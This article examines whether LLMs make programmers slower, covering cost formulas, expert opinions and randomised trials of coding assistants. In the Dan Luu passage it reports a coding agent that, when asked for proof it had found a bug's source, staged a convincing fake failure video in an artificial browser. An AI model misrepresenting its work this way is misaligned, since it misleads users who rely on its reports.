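# Are Large Language Models Worse Than Useless for Writing Code? The Claim and the Evidence

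## What the claim says and what would count against it

Large language models (LLMs) are computer programs that generate text, including source code, the written instructions that make up a program. Programmers have used them to write code since 2021, and they disagree about whether the models help. Many report saving a lot of time. Others hold that checking and repairing the output takes more time than the models save. In its strong form, their claim is that using an LLM to write code leaves the user or organisation worse off than not using one, once all the drawbacks are counted.

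Those costs include the time spent phrasing the request, reading the output and fixing it, as well as bugs or security holes that may surface months later in code that nobody on the team fully understands. It matters just as much that the alternative is code written by people, which has its own faults. Senko Rašić (2026), in *We're all bad at writing software*, is cautiously optimistic for this reason: "I don't trust LLMs, but I don't trust humans either." That establishes the baseline, but careless human code is no evidence that generated code is better.

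"Worse off" is also a stronger verdict than "no better off". In January 2025 David Crawshaw, a co-founder of the networking company Tailscale, expressed sympathy with engineers who call the models "useless", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced on his weblog. A useless tool leaves its users roughly where they started, but the strong form of the claim is true only if the models leave them worse off. A study that finds no gain therefore counts against the enthusiasts' view, but it isn't good evidence for the strong form.

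### Three readings of the claim

The strong form does not specify which work it covers, and what would refute it depends on the answer.

On the universal reading, the tools do harm on every task, so one sound counterexample is enough to refute it. The user must have wanted the result anyway and checked it, and the result must not create extra work later. Salvatore Sanfilippo (antirez), the creator of the Redis database, published two good candidates in early 2024. GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, took thirty seconds to write a script for charting the training of a small neural network. Another script, which calculated average nightly prices from a file of Airbnb bookings, worked on the first try. Anyone can check a chart or a table of prices against the data, and small private scripts need little maintenance. Both examples come from one programmer's account, but they are easy to repeat,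 and they show that the universal reading was already false of the tools available in early 2024.

The average reading, that the tools sometimes help but do net harm across the coding work people actually do, is harder to refute. Suppose a tool saves ten minutes on each of nine tasks and wastes two hours on the tenth. The user can truthfully report nine successes but has lost half an hour overall. Refuting this reading requires averages over a representative set of tasks and developers, free of selection effects (distortions that arise when the people or tasks in a study differ systematically from those left out).

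It also matters who decides when to use the tool, because the average effect of having it available is not the same as the average effect of using it on everything. Sanfilippo reported that he had learned which jobs to give to the models and which go faster without them. A programmer with that judgement can get the gains and avoid most of the losses. An employee under pressure to use the tools everywhere cannot, and the newsletter The Pragmatic Engineer reports that companies such as Meta and Uber track AI use in performance reviews.

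The third reading confines the harm to a specified kind of work, most often expert maintenance, in which experienced developers change the codebase, or full source code, of a large, old program. Jarkko Sakkinen, who writes patches for the Linux kernel by hand, gave a version of it in 2026, writing that for someone who knows a project very well, "it might be also easier to just write code" than to describe the change in English for a model to turn back into code. Only studies of expert maintenance can test that version of the reading, so a quick success on a new project does not refute it. *93% of Developers Use AI Coding Tools. Productivity Hasn't Moved* summarises an early 2025 trial by the research group METR, in which experienced developers took 19% longer with AI on codebases they knew. That result supports the expert-maintenance reading for the tools of that time, but it does not establish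 the average reading.

### How the tools work and how they changed

To write code, a language model takes in the text so far, which may include the user's request and parts of the codebase. It computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a fragment of one), picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats. The model learns to assign these probabilities by training on a vast amount of existing text and code. The companies that build the models also train them on automatically graded programming exercises, which makes correct programs more likely but doesn't guarantee them.

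Enthusiasts sometimes compare the models to compilers, the programs that translate human-readable code into machine instructions, and predict that people will stop reading generated code just as they stopped reading compiler output. The security firm Trail of Bits objects in *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) that models, unlike compilers, are not deterministic. A programmer can rely on a compiler's output without reading it because the compiler follows fixed rules of translation. A model may give different answers to the same request, and any of them may be wrong.

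The first products were coding assistants, which suggest code while a person does the work. GitHub Copilot, launched in 2021 by the code-hosting company GitHub, completed the line or function that the programmer was typing. From late 2022, ChatGPT let programmers describe a problem in a chat window and paste the answer into their files. Coding agents, which spread in 2025 and 2026, plan a change, edit files, run programs and retry by themselves until they mark the task as done. Willison (2026) defines agents by whether the model's code is "compiled, executed, tested or otherwise exercised by tools in a loop." Error messages from the loop are added to the model's input, so the agent corrects many mistakes before a person sees them, but mistakes that no test detects remain.

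These tools also require very different amounts of human attention. In January 2026, the entrepreneur Dan Shapiro proposed a scale of AI-assisted programming, which Willison described. The scale runs from "spicy autocomplete" to a "dark software factory". In between, the programmer goes from reviewing every line the model writes, to being a full-time reviewer, to being a manager who works on plans while agents do the rest. "Using a language model to write code" covers all of these, and a finding about one may not apply to another.

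A finding from one year also may not carry over to the next. In 2023, a contributor to the linguistics blog Language Log gave Google's Bard simple text-modification instructions and concluded, in *LLMs as coders?*, that such models "can't be relied on even for very simple programming tasks". Stephen Diehl's *The Stochastic Code Monkey Theorem* describes a 2025 model that could find a single typo in hundreds of thousands of lines and then got stuck on a basic text edit. By 2026, Willison was getting agents to produce complete, working computer games from a single prompt.

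James Bennett, a veteran web developer, responded to the argument from progress in *Let's talk about LLMs* in April 2026. He notes that advocates announced a revolutionary leap with each earlier model and now concede that those models fell short, and he asks why anyone should believe them this time. He adds that reports of uneven gains and falling stability have stayed much the same across several generations of models. His first point is a fair criticism of the advocates' credibility, but it doesn't establish how well the current tools work, which has to be measured directly.

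Most professional programming consists of changes to an existing codebase. A developer submits a proposed change, called a pull request, and colleagues read and check it, which is called code review. Automated tests, small programs that run the code and compare its results with the expected ones, do part of the checking. If the change passes these checks, someone merges it into the codebase. Generated code goes through the same process, and its checking time is the time people need to find out whether it is right.

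### Who holds which position

None of the critics quoted here uses the phrase "worse than useless", and few people defend the universal reading. The policy of Asahi Linux, a volunteer project that brings Linux to Apple's computers, comes closest. Its board calls language models "unsuitable for use as software engineering tools" and bans them from contributions. Much of its case concerns copyright and energy and water use, and those objections would apply however good the code was. The board also argues that only someone who already knows the problem area can catch the model's errors, and that such a person has no reason to ask. But experts do have a reason, which is to avoid tedious work. Sanfilippo could have written the booking script by hand but preferred to spend the time on something else.

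Other critics conclude from their own work that the models do net harm, but nearly all of them make exceptions. In May 2026 George Hotz, who runs the machine-learning project tinygrad, published a post that The Decoder covered in *George Hotz says coding agents will be "one of the most costly mistakes"*. After six months of testing, Hotz found that the models produce prototypes quickly but fail on the fine details. Yet he also wrote in the post, "I'm not saying that AI isn't useful, it clearly is", which programmers quoted in a discussion that rcalixte opened on the forum Lobsters. According to Augment Code, which sells coding tools and so has a stake in the matter, Hotz partly retracted the harsher judgement in June.

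Jani Hartikainen (2026), in *Why I don't use AI coding tools (and why science agrees)*, is as blunt: "Attempting to slot GenAI tools into my work is a waste of time." Hartikainen works on a complicated product more than ten years old, and describes asking Claude, Anthropic's model, for some matrix calculations and getting working code after much trial and error. A slight change in the requirements then revealed that the operations were in the wrong order and the code had worked by coincidence. Hartikainen does make an exception for trivial tasks and chores. The case illustrates the expert-maintenance reading well, but it is one person's experience and so weak evidence for the average reading.

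Maya Posch (2026) argues in *Revisiting Using AI Coding Assistants* that generated code is "just as likely to be correct as completely wrong", so the user must test and review everything and can never come to trust the tool. Whether a tool that is right half the time does harm depends on how the effort of checking its code compares with the time saved when the code is right. Posch's first trial used Claude Haiku 4.5, a small and cheap model, and readers objected to that choice.

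Alex Ewerlöf (2026), in *Coding is NOT solved*, says that people who believe language models write decent code "don't understand how code works". But Ewerlöf is an early adopter who builds products on the models, and says nobody needs to read the code in some cases, including proofs of concept and personal software. Bennett says only "I don't see much of a gain from LLMs" in building database-backed web applications, where older tools could already generate the routine parts, and does not claim that personal use does harm.

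Many views fall in the middle of the range. In *The naked truth about AI-assisted coding* (2026), Krasimir Tsonev calls the practice "useful but overhyped", good for first drafts and repetitive code but little help in building systems that stay reliable. Developers who spoke to MIT Technology Review in late 2025, in an article that Slashdot excerpted, mostly agreed that the tools excel at writing repetitive code and tests, fixing bugs and explaining unfamiliar code to newcomers. But they regarded these tasks as a small part of an experienced engineer's workload.

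At the far end, some people find the tools reliably useful. Konstantin Ryabitsev, who looks after servers for the Linux kernel project and posts as Ryabitsev-Prime, wrote in 2026 that anyone who claims the models are not useful "is just plain wrong", or is using weak ones. Avdi Grimm, a programmer and author, goes further in *Is Successful Agentic Coding a Delusion?*, writing that agentic coding "works well, and it works better every month". Grimm reports fixes to longstanding bugs, large refactorings (reorganisations of code that leave its behaviour unchanged) and new features, all under close review and strict automated checks. Although Grimm is building a course on the subject, the account is some evidence against the view that the tools succeed only on new projects.

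Many first-hand reports still differ according to whether the code is new or old. In a comment under *On AI Coding and Its Discontents*, a mid-2026 post by the computer scientist Cal Newport, one developer describes loving Claude Code, Anthropic's agent, on a personal project and then having to redo most of the changes it made to a complex reinsurance system. Others report that software from new projects runs in production without unusual trouble. Grimm suspects that the organisation matters too, and that some workplaces make success with agents impossible.

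Some objections do not depend on usefulness. Stephen Brennan (2026), in *Why I Don't Have Fun With Claude Code*, grants that the tools are "actually getting good" but dislikes them because they automate the part of the job worth enjoying. Several replies to Ryabitsev reject the models on ethical grounds that would apply even if the output were perfect. Measuring productivity could not resolve these objections, and they support the strong form only if one counts such losses as harms.

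### What "productivity" measures

A tool can speed up coding without speeding up anything a customer would notice. Bennett draws on Fred Brooks, whose book *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) suggested that five-sixths of the time on a software task goes to things other than coding. If a tool cut the coding time to nothing, the task would still take five-sixths as long, and the developer would work only 1.2 times as fast. This is not a firm limit, because Brooks offered the fraction as a rule for scheduling, and half of the schedule was testing, which agents now partly do. But the remaining steps can still limit the overall speed, and Craig Hale (2026), in *AI agents are great at writing new code*, identifies human review as the next bottleneck.

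The amount of code is an even worse guide, because somebody must maintain that code. In *The L in "LLM" Stands for Lying*, Steven Wittens responds to boasts of ten or a hundred times more lines by saying that every line of code a team depends on "is a liability". The amount of software released is a better measure, though a release may contain features that nobody wants.

A speed gain (how much faster given tasks get done) can differ from a value gain (how much more useful work results). Sanfilippo also described using ChatGPT to help write a Bluetooth program in a half-forgotten programming language. Without the model, he would not have written the program, because it was worth less than the hours it would have taken. Counting those hours as saved would therefore overstate the benefit.

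Researchers have two main ways to isolate a tool's effect on any of these quantities. In a randomised trial, they randomly choose which people or tasks may use the tool, so that the groups have no other systematic differences. In a difference-in-differences study, they compare the change over time among adopters with the change among those who have not adopted the tool yet, assuming that both groups would have followed parallel trends without it. Both kinds of study usually report a confidence interval, the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data.

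Wittig, Mailach and Siegmund (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed 45 papers and reports published since 2023 on coding assistants and the people who use them. They found 187 distinct measures of productivity or related outcomes such as satisfaction, with a typical study using about five. One study measured "task completion time" in seconds, while another used a questionnaire rating. The reviewers judged a pooled estimate of the effect infeasible, so they coded the direction of each result in the 27 papers that examined productivity explicitly. The table splits the 167 results in two ways, by how a study reported them and by whether they rest on developers' perceptions.

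| Kind of result | Positive | Negative | Neutral | Mixed | Number of results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency described in words | 81.5% | 13.0% | 5.6% | 0.0% | 54 |
| Shares of respondents | 56.8% | 0.0% | 29.7% | 13.5% | 37 |
| Statistical test | 53.9% | 13.2% | 31.6% | 1.3% | 76 |
| Perceived by developers | 71.1% | 6.7% | 16.7% | 5.6% | 90 |
| Measured objectively | 54.5% | 14.3% | 29.9% | 1.3% | 77 |
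| All results | 63.5% | 10.2% | 22.8% | 3.6% | 167 |

The tools look better when the evidence is less rigorous. The questionnaires may be part of the reason. A developer who disagrees with "My productivity is improved using the AI tool" may have noticed no change or may have lost time, and the answer does not show which. Developers also judged the tools more harshly than their own results. Five of the eight findings about the quality of the tools themselves, mostly their accuracy, were negative.

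Findings of harm are a minority in every row of the table, which is hard to reconcile with the universal reading. The table doesn't rule out the average reading, because it counts the direction of each result and ignores the size, so a large loss counts the same as a small gain. Several results also often come from the same paper. In 34 of the 45 papers, subjects were observed on a single occasion, so those studies were unlikely to detect harms that appear months later, which the strong form of the claim partly relies on.

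Wittig and colleagues conclude that the literature gives no single answer to whether coding assistants raise productivity in general, and that researchers should ask under which conditions they do. The evidence on those conditions is thin. The 27 productivity papers discuss 44 factors that might alter the effect, 21 of which appear only in METR's trial. Junior developers tend to gain more than others, while the findings for senior developers range from benefits that only they receive to declines. Gains also shrink as tasks grow more complex. This pattern somewhat favors the expert-maintenance reading, but only a handful of papers support each part of the pattern.

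## When checking the output costs more than writing the code

In *The Futzing Fraction*, the programmer Glyph Lefkowitz (2025) devised a formula to calculate whether it takes longer to ask a language model for code, check it and retry than to do the task by hand.

### Lefkowitz's formula

For each attempt with the tool, the user spends W minutes writing the prompt, I minutes waiting for the model to run, and C minutes checking the output. E is the price of the attempt, converted into the minutes of a worker's time that the same money would buy. The total for one attempt is therefore W + I + C + E minutes, whether or not it succeeds.

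P is the probability that an attempt succeeds. Lefkowitz sets a demanding standard for success: the output must finish the task, so that the user needs no further prompt. If every attempt has the same chance and the user keeps going until one works, the average number of attempts is 1/P. With a success rate of one in three, for example, the user needs three attempts on average. The expected time is the cost of one attempt divided by P, and dividing that by H, the time the task takes a person without the tool, gives the "futzing fraction":

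FF = (W + I + C + E) / (P × H)

Below 1, the tool saves time. Above 1, the user would have finished sooner by hand.

In Lefkowitz's example, a task takes 45 minutes by hand. Writing the prompt takes 5 minutes, running the model takes 1 and checking the output takes 5, so an attempt takes 11 minutes, and its price is negligible. The table shows the result at four success rates. The last column, which is not from Lefkowitz's post, covers a user who tries once and does the task by hand if the attempt fails.

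| Success rate (P) | Futzing fraction | Expected minutes, retrying until it works | Expected minutes, giving up after one failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 0.49 | 22 | 33.5 |
| 1/3 | 0.73 | 33 | 41 |
| 1/4 | 0.98 | 44 | 44.75 |
| 1/5 | 1.22 | 55 | 47 |

When the fraction equals 1, the tool saves as much time as it takes. Solving for P gives the break-even success rate, which here is 11/45, or about 24% of attempts.

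Giving up after one failure does not change the break-even rate. A user who tries once spends 11 minutes and then, with probability 1 − P, another 45. The average total is less than 45 minutes exactly when P is above 11/45. Each attempt, including a retry, uses 11 minutes for a chance of saving 45. At a success rate of one in five, each attempt loses 2 minutes on average, and a user who retries until the tool succeeds makes an average of five attempts. Giving up after one failure limits the loss on any task to 11 minutes, while the loss from retrying has no limit. But it also reduces the average gain when the tool works well, from 23 minutes to 11.5 at a success rate of one half.

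*GDPval* (OpenAI, 2025), which tests models on many kinds of professional tasks, including coding, includes the same calculation. The tasks took experts 404 minutes on average and reviewing a model's work took 109, so the break-even success rate was between 27% and 28%. Graders preferred GPT-4o's work to the expert's in 12.5% of cases. At that rate, an expert who tried GPT-4o once and did the task by hand if it failed would work at 0.87 times the normal speed, and one who kept retrying would work at 0.46 times. With GPT-5, whose work was preferred 39% of the time, both approaches would make the expert faster, at 1.12 and 1.39 times the normal speed. These speeds are calculated rather than measured, and they are harsh on the models because they treat any output worse than the expert's as useless. Graders most often rated GPT-5's losing entries "acceptable but subpar".

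Lefkowitz considers the 45-minute example absurdly generous to the tool and argues that people underestimate C and overestimate P. Generated answers always sound expert, so the shortcuts people use to judge a colleague's competence don't work on them. A wrong answer can also waste more than one person's time. Lefkowitz imagines Bob, a junior developer, who believes a model's false explanation of a system and builds on it. Alice, a senior colleague, then has to untangle the misunderstanding, so C should include both people's time.

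Other assumptions in the example are unfavourable to the tool. Lefkowitz counts the whole wait as lost, but someone using a coding agent can do other work in the meantime. Tasks can also be much longer than 45 minutes. If the 11 minutes of overhead gave a chance of saving three hours of work, a 6% success rate would be enough, although longer tasks usually need more checking. One developer interviewed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026) named cost as the greatest difficulty with the tools. But in the real sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analysed, even the most expensive way of working had a median cost of $2.71 per 100 lines that users kept, which is less than three minutes' pay for a programmer who costs a dollar a minute.

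### Faults that nobody catches

Lefkowitz acknowledges that checking can miss errors, but the formula assumes that it catches every wrong answer. At a success rate of one half, the tool saves 23 minutes per task. If using it also adds a 5% chance of a hidden fault that takes eight hours to fix, the expected repair time is 24 minutes per task, which is more than the tool saves.

Only the faults the tool adds count against it. If a programmer's own code would have had such a fault in 10% of cases and the assisted code has one in 15%, the tool is responsible for the extra 5 percentage points. If the tool catches some of the programmer's own mistakes, the difference may be negative, and the tool gains on both counts.

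In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) avoids guessing how much time a fault takes to deal with by working backwards to a "break-even defect cost", which is the time saved per task divided by the increase in the share of faulty results. In the example, it is 23 minutes divided by 0.05, or 460 minutes. A team that usually spends less than that on an escaped fault saves time overall. It almost certainly spends less on a fault in a throwaway chart, but may spend more on one in a payment system.

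Users also partly choose how long to spend checking, and those who check less appear faster. Lijo models a worker who needs five minutes on average to find a fault when there is one, and who loses ten hours if a fault is missed. If the model makes mistakes fairly often and the worker believes it to be ten times as reliable as it is, the worker appears to save about 12 minutes per task compared with one who judges it correctly, but loses 33.5 minutes once the extra faults are counted. A study that measures only time could therefore report a speed gain where the tool does net harm.

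### Berry's hypothesis

Daniel Berry, a computer scientist at the University of Waterloo, makes a more pessimistic calculation in a 2025 draft of *The True Cost of AI Assistance to Programming of Software*. He teaches students not to start programming before finding out what the customer wants. If a tenth of the early code is wrong, and correcting code takes ten times as much work as writing it properly, the corrections take as much work as writing all the early code did. Berry applied the same reasoning to language models after reading that about a quarter of ChatGPT's code was wrong. A quarter times ten is 2.5, so correcting a generated program should take 2.5 times as much work as writing it by hand.

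Berry expects the true figure to be higher. People normally correct code that they or their colleagues wrote, but a model's user has to study unfamiliar code without knowing where the faults are, or whether there are any. In the abstract of a later version, Berry raises the share of wrong code to half and the cost to five times that of writing the program. The magazine IEEE Software published Berry's paper in 2026.

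Neither input supports the result. The error rate comes partly from *Refining ChatGPT-Generated Code* (Liu, Le-Cong and colleagues, 2023), which tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT on 2,033 exercises from the practice site LeetCode, in both Python and Java. Of the 4,066 programs, 2,756 were correct, 1,082 gave wrong output and 177 crashed or failed to compile. Roughly a quarter of the programs gave wrong output on a first attempt, but that doesn't mean a quarter of the code needed rewriting. One short program returned an average of 2 instead of 2.375 because it rounded down when dividing, and changing one line would fix it. The model is also more than three years old, and later ones succeed on far harder tasks.

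The tenfold multiplier is an even worse fit. Berry takes it from a table of studies of requirements errors, which are mistakes about what a program is supposed to do. In that table, fixing such an error during coding costs ten times as much as fixing it while the requirements are still being prepared, not ten times as much as writing the code. The studies also concern human-written software, in which a misunderstanding may have spread through months of work, while an error in a generated function that fails a test a minute after it was written has had no time to spread.

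The multiplier is doubtful even for human-written software. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined 171 projects from 2006 to 2014 and found no evidence that problems consistently cost much more to fix later. They traced nearly every citation of the effect to a 1981 textbook and related works. All the projects used a development method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers, so the result may not hold everywhere. Berry also has doubts about some of the data, and could not find the IBM report behind one often-repeated set of figures.

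The calculation also leaves out the option of throwing faulty code away and writing it by hand, which takes a tenth of the effort assumed for repairing it. Suppose a quarter of attempts fail in Lefkowitz's example, and the user replaces each failure with handwritten code. The expected time is 11 minutes plus a quarter of 45, or about 22 minutes, roughly half the time the task takes without the tool. Berry recommends the same remedy for buggy human code ("Start All Over!") and complains that managers won't accept it. Rewriting takes more work once other code depends on the faulty part, so Berry's concern makes more sense for faults that stay hidden.

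Berry's stated hypothesis is narrower than the calculation. It is that people spend significantly more effort correcting a model's code than correcting their own code for the same requirements. That could be true even if total effort falls, because the model did the writing. In a footnote about a possible experiment, Berry grants that the extra correction time might offset the writing time saved, leaving the total times about the same. Confirming the hypothesis would therefore not establish the strong form of the claim.

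The closest thing to a test is *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, 95% of them professional developers. Some participants wrote code with or without an AI assistant, and new participants then extended that code without AI. Those who extended AI-assisted code did not differ significantly from the others in the time they took or the quality of their work. This is evidence against the idea that assisted code is harder to change. It does not address Berry's point about familiarity, because everyone in the second phase was working on somebody else's code.

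### Reading code versus writing it

Miguel Grinberg, a developer who writes programming tutorials, argued in a 2025 blog post that reviewing unfamiliar code takes at least as long as writing it. He takes responsibility for all the code in his projects, so he has to review every generated line carefully. In Lefkowitz's terms, C is at least as large as H. The futzing fraction is then above 1 even for a model that is always right, so no improvement in accuracy could make the tool worth using.

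The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on its premise about C. The next table changes only the checking time in Lefkowitz's example. The last column gives the speed with a perfect model as a multiple of the speed by hand. Lijo points out that the time spent prompting, waiting and checking always limits this speedup.

| Minutes of checking per attempt | Break-even success rate | Speed with a perfect model |
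|---|---|---|
| 5 | 24% | 4.1 times |
| 15 | 47% | 2.1 times |
| 30 | 80% | 1.25 times |
| 39 | 100% | no change |
| 45 | none | 0.88 times |

In *Reviewing AI Code Is Not A Viable Argument*, Depierre (2026) concludes from research on code review that reviewers lose effectiveness after about an hour and find few defects at speeds above 400 lines per hour. Depierre estimates that a developer who reviews everything properly can commit a few thousand lines a day at best, and more realistically under a thousand.

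This limits how much the tools can help but doesn't show that they make things worse, though Depierre presents it as a reason to doubt that they help at all. Writing 400 lines in an hour means finishing nearly seven lines a minute, which hardly anyone can keep up. At that speed of review, checking takes much less time than writing, so Grinberg's premise holds only for code that must be read far more slowly. Depierre replies that the limits come from human-written code and that early evidence suggests generated code is harder to review. Depierre also says that more studies of how quickly and how well people find defects in generated code could count against the argument.

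Some code does demand much slower reading. Lemmer-Webber (2026), in *Faulty Towers, vibe sickness, and the vibe bobsled*, retells an experiment by Ka-Ping Yee and David Wagner, who planted three bugs in a 100-line stretch of a voting program. They told expert reviewers which lines to look at, but the reviewers spent about 20 hours in total and none found the hardest bug. Lemmer-Webber concludes that people have no hope of reviewing everything the models produce. But Yee and Wagner chose bugs that an insider could use to rig an election, and people had written the program. If review is that unreliable, it doesn't protect against a colleague's mistakes either, yet teams merge human-written code every day after much lighter checks.

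Reviewers may also spend extra time on generated code without benefit. In an eye-tracking study, *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), 32 practitioners reviewed code labelled as written by a language model or by a person, though people had written all of it. The participants looked longer at the code labelled as generated when it was long or complex, but their eye movements showed no sign of a more thorough review. Some of the time spent checking generated code thus comes from reviewers' distrust of it.

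Often one person saves time by generating code and another has to check it. A contributor can save an hour and take up two hours of a volunteer maintainer's time, so the strong form of the claim could be true of a project even if every contributor works faster. In February 2026 the open-source programmer Armin Ronacher described a project that limits how many changes need review by automatically closing pull requests from people its maintainers do not trust. Time also doesn't measure how tiring the reviewing is. A practitioner quoted in *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) felt more drained after a few hours of reading generated code than after twice as long writing code.

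### The argument from understanding

Lemmer-Webber makes a deeper version of Grinberg's argument, writing that the slow parts of programming are not typing but review and "theory-building", which means working out how the program functions and why. Programmers build that understanding as they write code by hand, but if they accept generated code, they must build it afterwards or do without it.

Suppose that 35 of the 45 minutes in Lefkowitz's example go into understanding the problem and the code, and that this takes just as long when the model writes the code. Checking then takes 35 minutes, and each attempt takes 41 minutes in total. Even a model that never makes mistakes would save only 4 minutes, and a model would have to succeed on 91% of attempts to break even.

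Developers who don't take the time to understand AI-written code save time now but may lose more later. A developer interviewed for *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* had submitted mostly AI-written code in the first month of a job, and "couldn't answer why the code was structured that way" when reviewers asked. Lemmer-Webber thinks nearly all users drift in this direction, and cites Simon Willison as an example. Willison once had a rule not to commit any code he couldn't explain to somebody else. About a year later, he admitted that he no longer reviewed every line, even for production software.

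But programmers have always relied on code they do not fully understand, such as libraries written by strangers. They need to know what the code does and whether they can trust it. The argument from understanding is strongest for the central parts of a program that a team will keep changing for years, and it barely applies to code that nobody will need to change.

### Cheaper ways to check

A coding agent can run automated tests to catch some faulty code before the user has to read it. Take the worst case in the first table, where one attempt in five succeeds and the user needs 55 minutes on average. Suppose that existing tests pass every correct attempt and catch three-quarters of the wrong ones, and that the agent retries by itself until the tests pass. Half of the results that reach the user are then correct, so the user needs two on average. Each result takes 5 minutes of prompting, 2.5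 of waiting and 5 of checking, for an expected total of 25 minutes. With the same model, the tests have turned a loss of 10 minutes into a gain of 20. If somebody first has to write the tests, that time counts as well.

Dan Luu (2026), in *Agentic test processes, LLM benchmarks, and other notes on agentic coding*, goes further and is comfortable shipping code that no person has reviewed. Luu spent a decade at Centaur, a chip company that reviewed code only when someone asked for a second opinion. It relied instead on about 20 test engineers, as many as it had designers, who kept some 1,000 machines generating and running tests. Most of the tests used fuzzing, in which a program generates large numbers of random inputs and checks for failures, so it can find mistakes that nobody thought of. By Luu's account, fewer than one significant bug a year reached users.

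Centaur shows that a complex product can be reliable without routine code review. It doesn't show that the same is true of generated code, because skilled people designed both the chips and the tests, and testing took about 55% of the company's effort. Luu says that models do this work poorly on their own. The engineers Luu talked to rated the tests that models write by default between worthless and marginally useful. Generated fuzzers often find real bugs within minutes but miss basic cases. When Luu asked one agent for proof that it had found the source of a bug, it produced a convincing video of a failure that it had staged in an artificial browser environment. A person still has to decide what to test and what counts as evidence, which takes less time than reading thousands of lines of code but more skill than many users have.

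Luu also describes a data analysis that is hard to reconcile with the idea that wrong output is wasted time. Whenever Luu looked, every part not yet corrected was wrong. Luu kept sending the model back with corrections and got an acceptable result for about five minutes of personal attention spread over a few days. Luu guesses that the work would otherwise have taken two days. The success rate per attempt was very low, but each attempt took Luu only seconds, and the failures moved the work forward. Lefkowitz's formula fits this case only if P is an average over the whole series of attempts, as Lefkowitz says in a footnote.

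Users can read routine code less closely because they know what it should look like. Willison's example, which Lemmer-Webber quotes, is a standard piece of web software that fetches records from a database. He knows the agent will get it right. But users can misjudge what is routine. Depierre objects that enthusiasts recommend the tools for shell scripts (short programs that issue commands to the operating system), in which one wrong punctuation mark can delete everything on a computer. One participant in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* thought setting up a project's folders was the task best suited to AI, then spent longer reorganising the result than others had spent setting up the folders by hand.

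### What the strong form has to assume

Programmers can choose which tasks to give the tool, which makes it much harder to defend the claim that it is worse than useless on average. Suppose a programmer's tasks each take 45 minutes by hand. Half of them suit the tool, which has a success rate of one half on those and one in ten on the rest. With the same tool and tasks, a programmer who can tell the two kinds apart and uses the tool only on the suitable ones averages 33.5 minutes per task. One who can't tell them apart averages 42.5 minutes when giving up on the tool after one failure, which is still slightly less than working by hand, and 66 minutes when retrying until it succeeds.

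Hidden faults aside, the average reading therefore requires one of two things. The first is that success rates are below break-even on nearly all tasks, which is hard to believe of current tools where checking is quick. In the sessions *SWE-chat* covers, 59.4% of the code agents produced survived into users' commits, although surviving code is not always correct and the rate doesn't measure the time spent reading it.

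Alternatively, users may be unable to tell which tasks suit the tool and may not stop when it fails. Lefkowitz gives a plausible reason, comparing the tools to slot machines. Users easily forget a ten-minute prompt that failed, but one that completes four hours of work feels like magic, so they may not notice that they spent six hours on failed prompts first. Users can be wrong about their own speed, and Lijo notes that the developers in METR's trial misjudged the effect of AI by about 40 percentage points. But a user doesn't need good judgement to follow Lefkowitz's advice and set a time limit before starting.

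Hidden faults could also make the strong form of the claim true, even for users who choose their tasks well and save time at first. The additional faults would have to be frequent or serious enough to outweigh the time saved, as in the example of the eight-hour repair.

The claim needs much weaker assumptions if it is only about experts maintaining code they know well. Such an expert may need only 20 minutes to make a change. Explaining the unwritten background to a model could take 10 minutes, and checking the result against the rest of the program another 10. With a minute of waiting, each attempt takes 21 minutes, so the expert loses time even if the model is right every time. A newcomer who needed three hours for the same change would break even at a success rate of 12%, if prompting and checking took no longer. Both would probably take the newcomer longer, because they know less about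 what to ask for and what could go wrong.

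## Controlled experiments on set tasks and inside companies

The worked examples so far depend on assumed success rates and checking times. A randomised trial doesn't need these assumptions, because its result already includes the time spent prompting, waiting and checking. The best-known trials took place between 2022 and 2024, with assistants much weaker than those of 2026.

### Set tasks

The most widely quoted figure comes from Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*. In May and June 2022, just before GitHub Copilot became generally available, they hired 95 professional programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and gave 45 of them, chosen at random, access to Copilot. Participants had an average of six years of coding experience, and most were between 25 and 34 and came from India or Pakistan.

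The task was to write a toy web server in JavaScript. The program had to read the text of a request for a file and return the right text in response, without handling any real network traffic. Participants started from a skeleton and could see twelve automated tests, and they were timed until their code passed all twelve. They earned $160 if they finished within 30 minutes and $20 if they took more than 150.

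Among those who finished, the Copilot group took 71 minutes on average and the other group took 161, which is 55.8% less time. The confidence interval runs from 21% to 89%, so Copilot clearly helped, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. Four people took more than 300 minutes, all in the group without Copilot, and the result holds when they are excluded. The Copilot users estimated that the tool had raised their productivity by 35%, which underestimated the benefit. The developers in METR's 2025 trial overestimated theirs.

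Everyone did the same task, so its difficulty could not differ between the groups. But the task was close to ideal for a language model. It was small and new, with no older code to break, and the tests did nearly all the checking, so C in Lefkowitz's formula was close to zero. Nobody had to maintain the servers afterwards, and Peng and colleagues did not examine the quality of the code.

Other early experiments gave mixed results. *The Role of GitHub Copilot on Software Development* (2025) summarises a six-week experiment at ANZ Bank in which the group with Copilot completed tasks 42% faster than the control group. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the research, mentions similar time savings in an experiment at the consultancy McKinsey, where more than 40 developers worked both with and without AI. In 2022, however, Vaithilingam, Zhang and Glassman found no statistically significant difference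 in completion time.

Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024) set a more realistic task in *How much does AI impact development speed?*. They recruited 96 full-time software engineers at Google in June and July 2024 and assigned half of them to use three of the company's AI features. One completed code as the engineer typed, one adapted pasted code to the code around it, and one turned written instructions into code.

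The engineers started from an unfinished change of ten files and 474 lines, which they had not seen before. They had to turn it into a service that saved messages from a fictional product to Google's storage system. This involved searching the company's code, editing and writing code, and updating the tests and the files that control how the program is built. The task was complete when all the tests passed.

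Engineers with AI took 96 minutes on average, against 114 without it. If the tools made no difference, a gap at least this large would arise by chance in about 4% of such trials (p = .038). Paradis and colleagues then adjusted for seniority, daily hours of coding and how often the engineers used AI. They estimated that AI cut the time by 21%, with an interval from 40% less time to 3% more. In the abstract, they report the 21% figure and write that AI "significantly shortened" the work, although only the unadjusted comparison is statistically significant. Times varied from under five minutes to four and a half hours, which makes an effect of this size hard to measure with 96 people.

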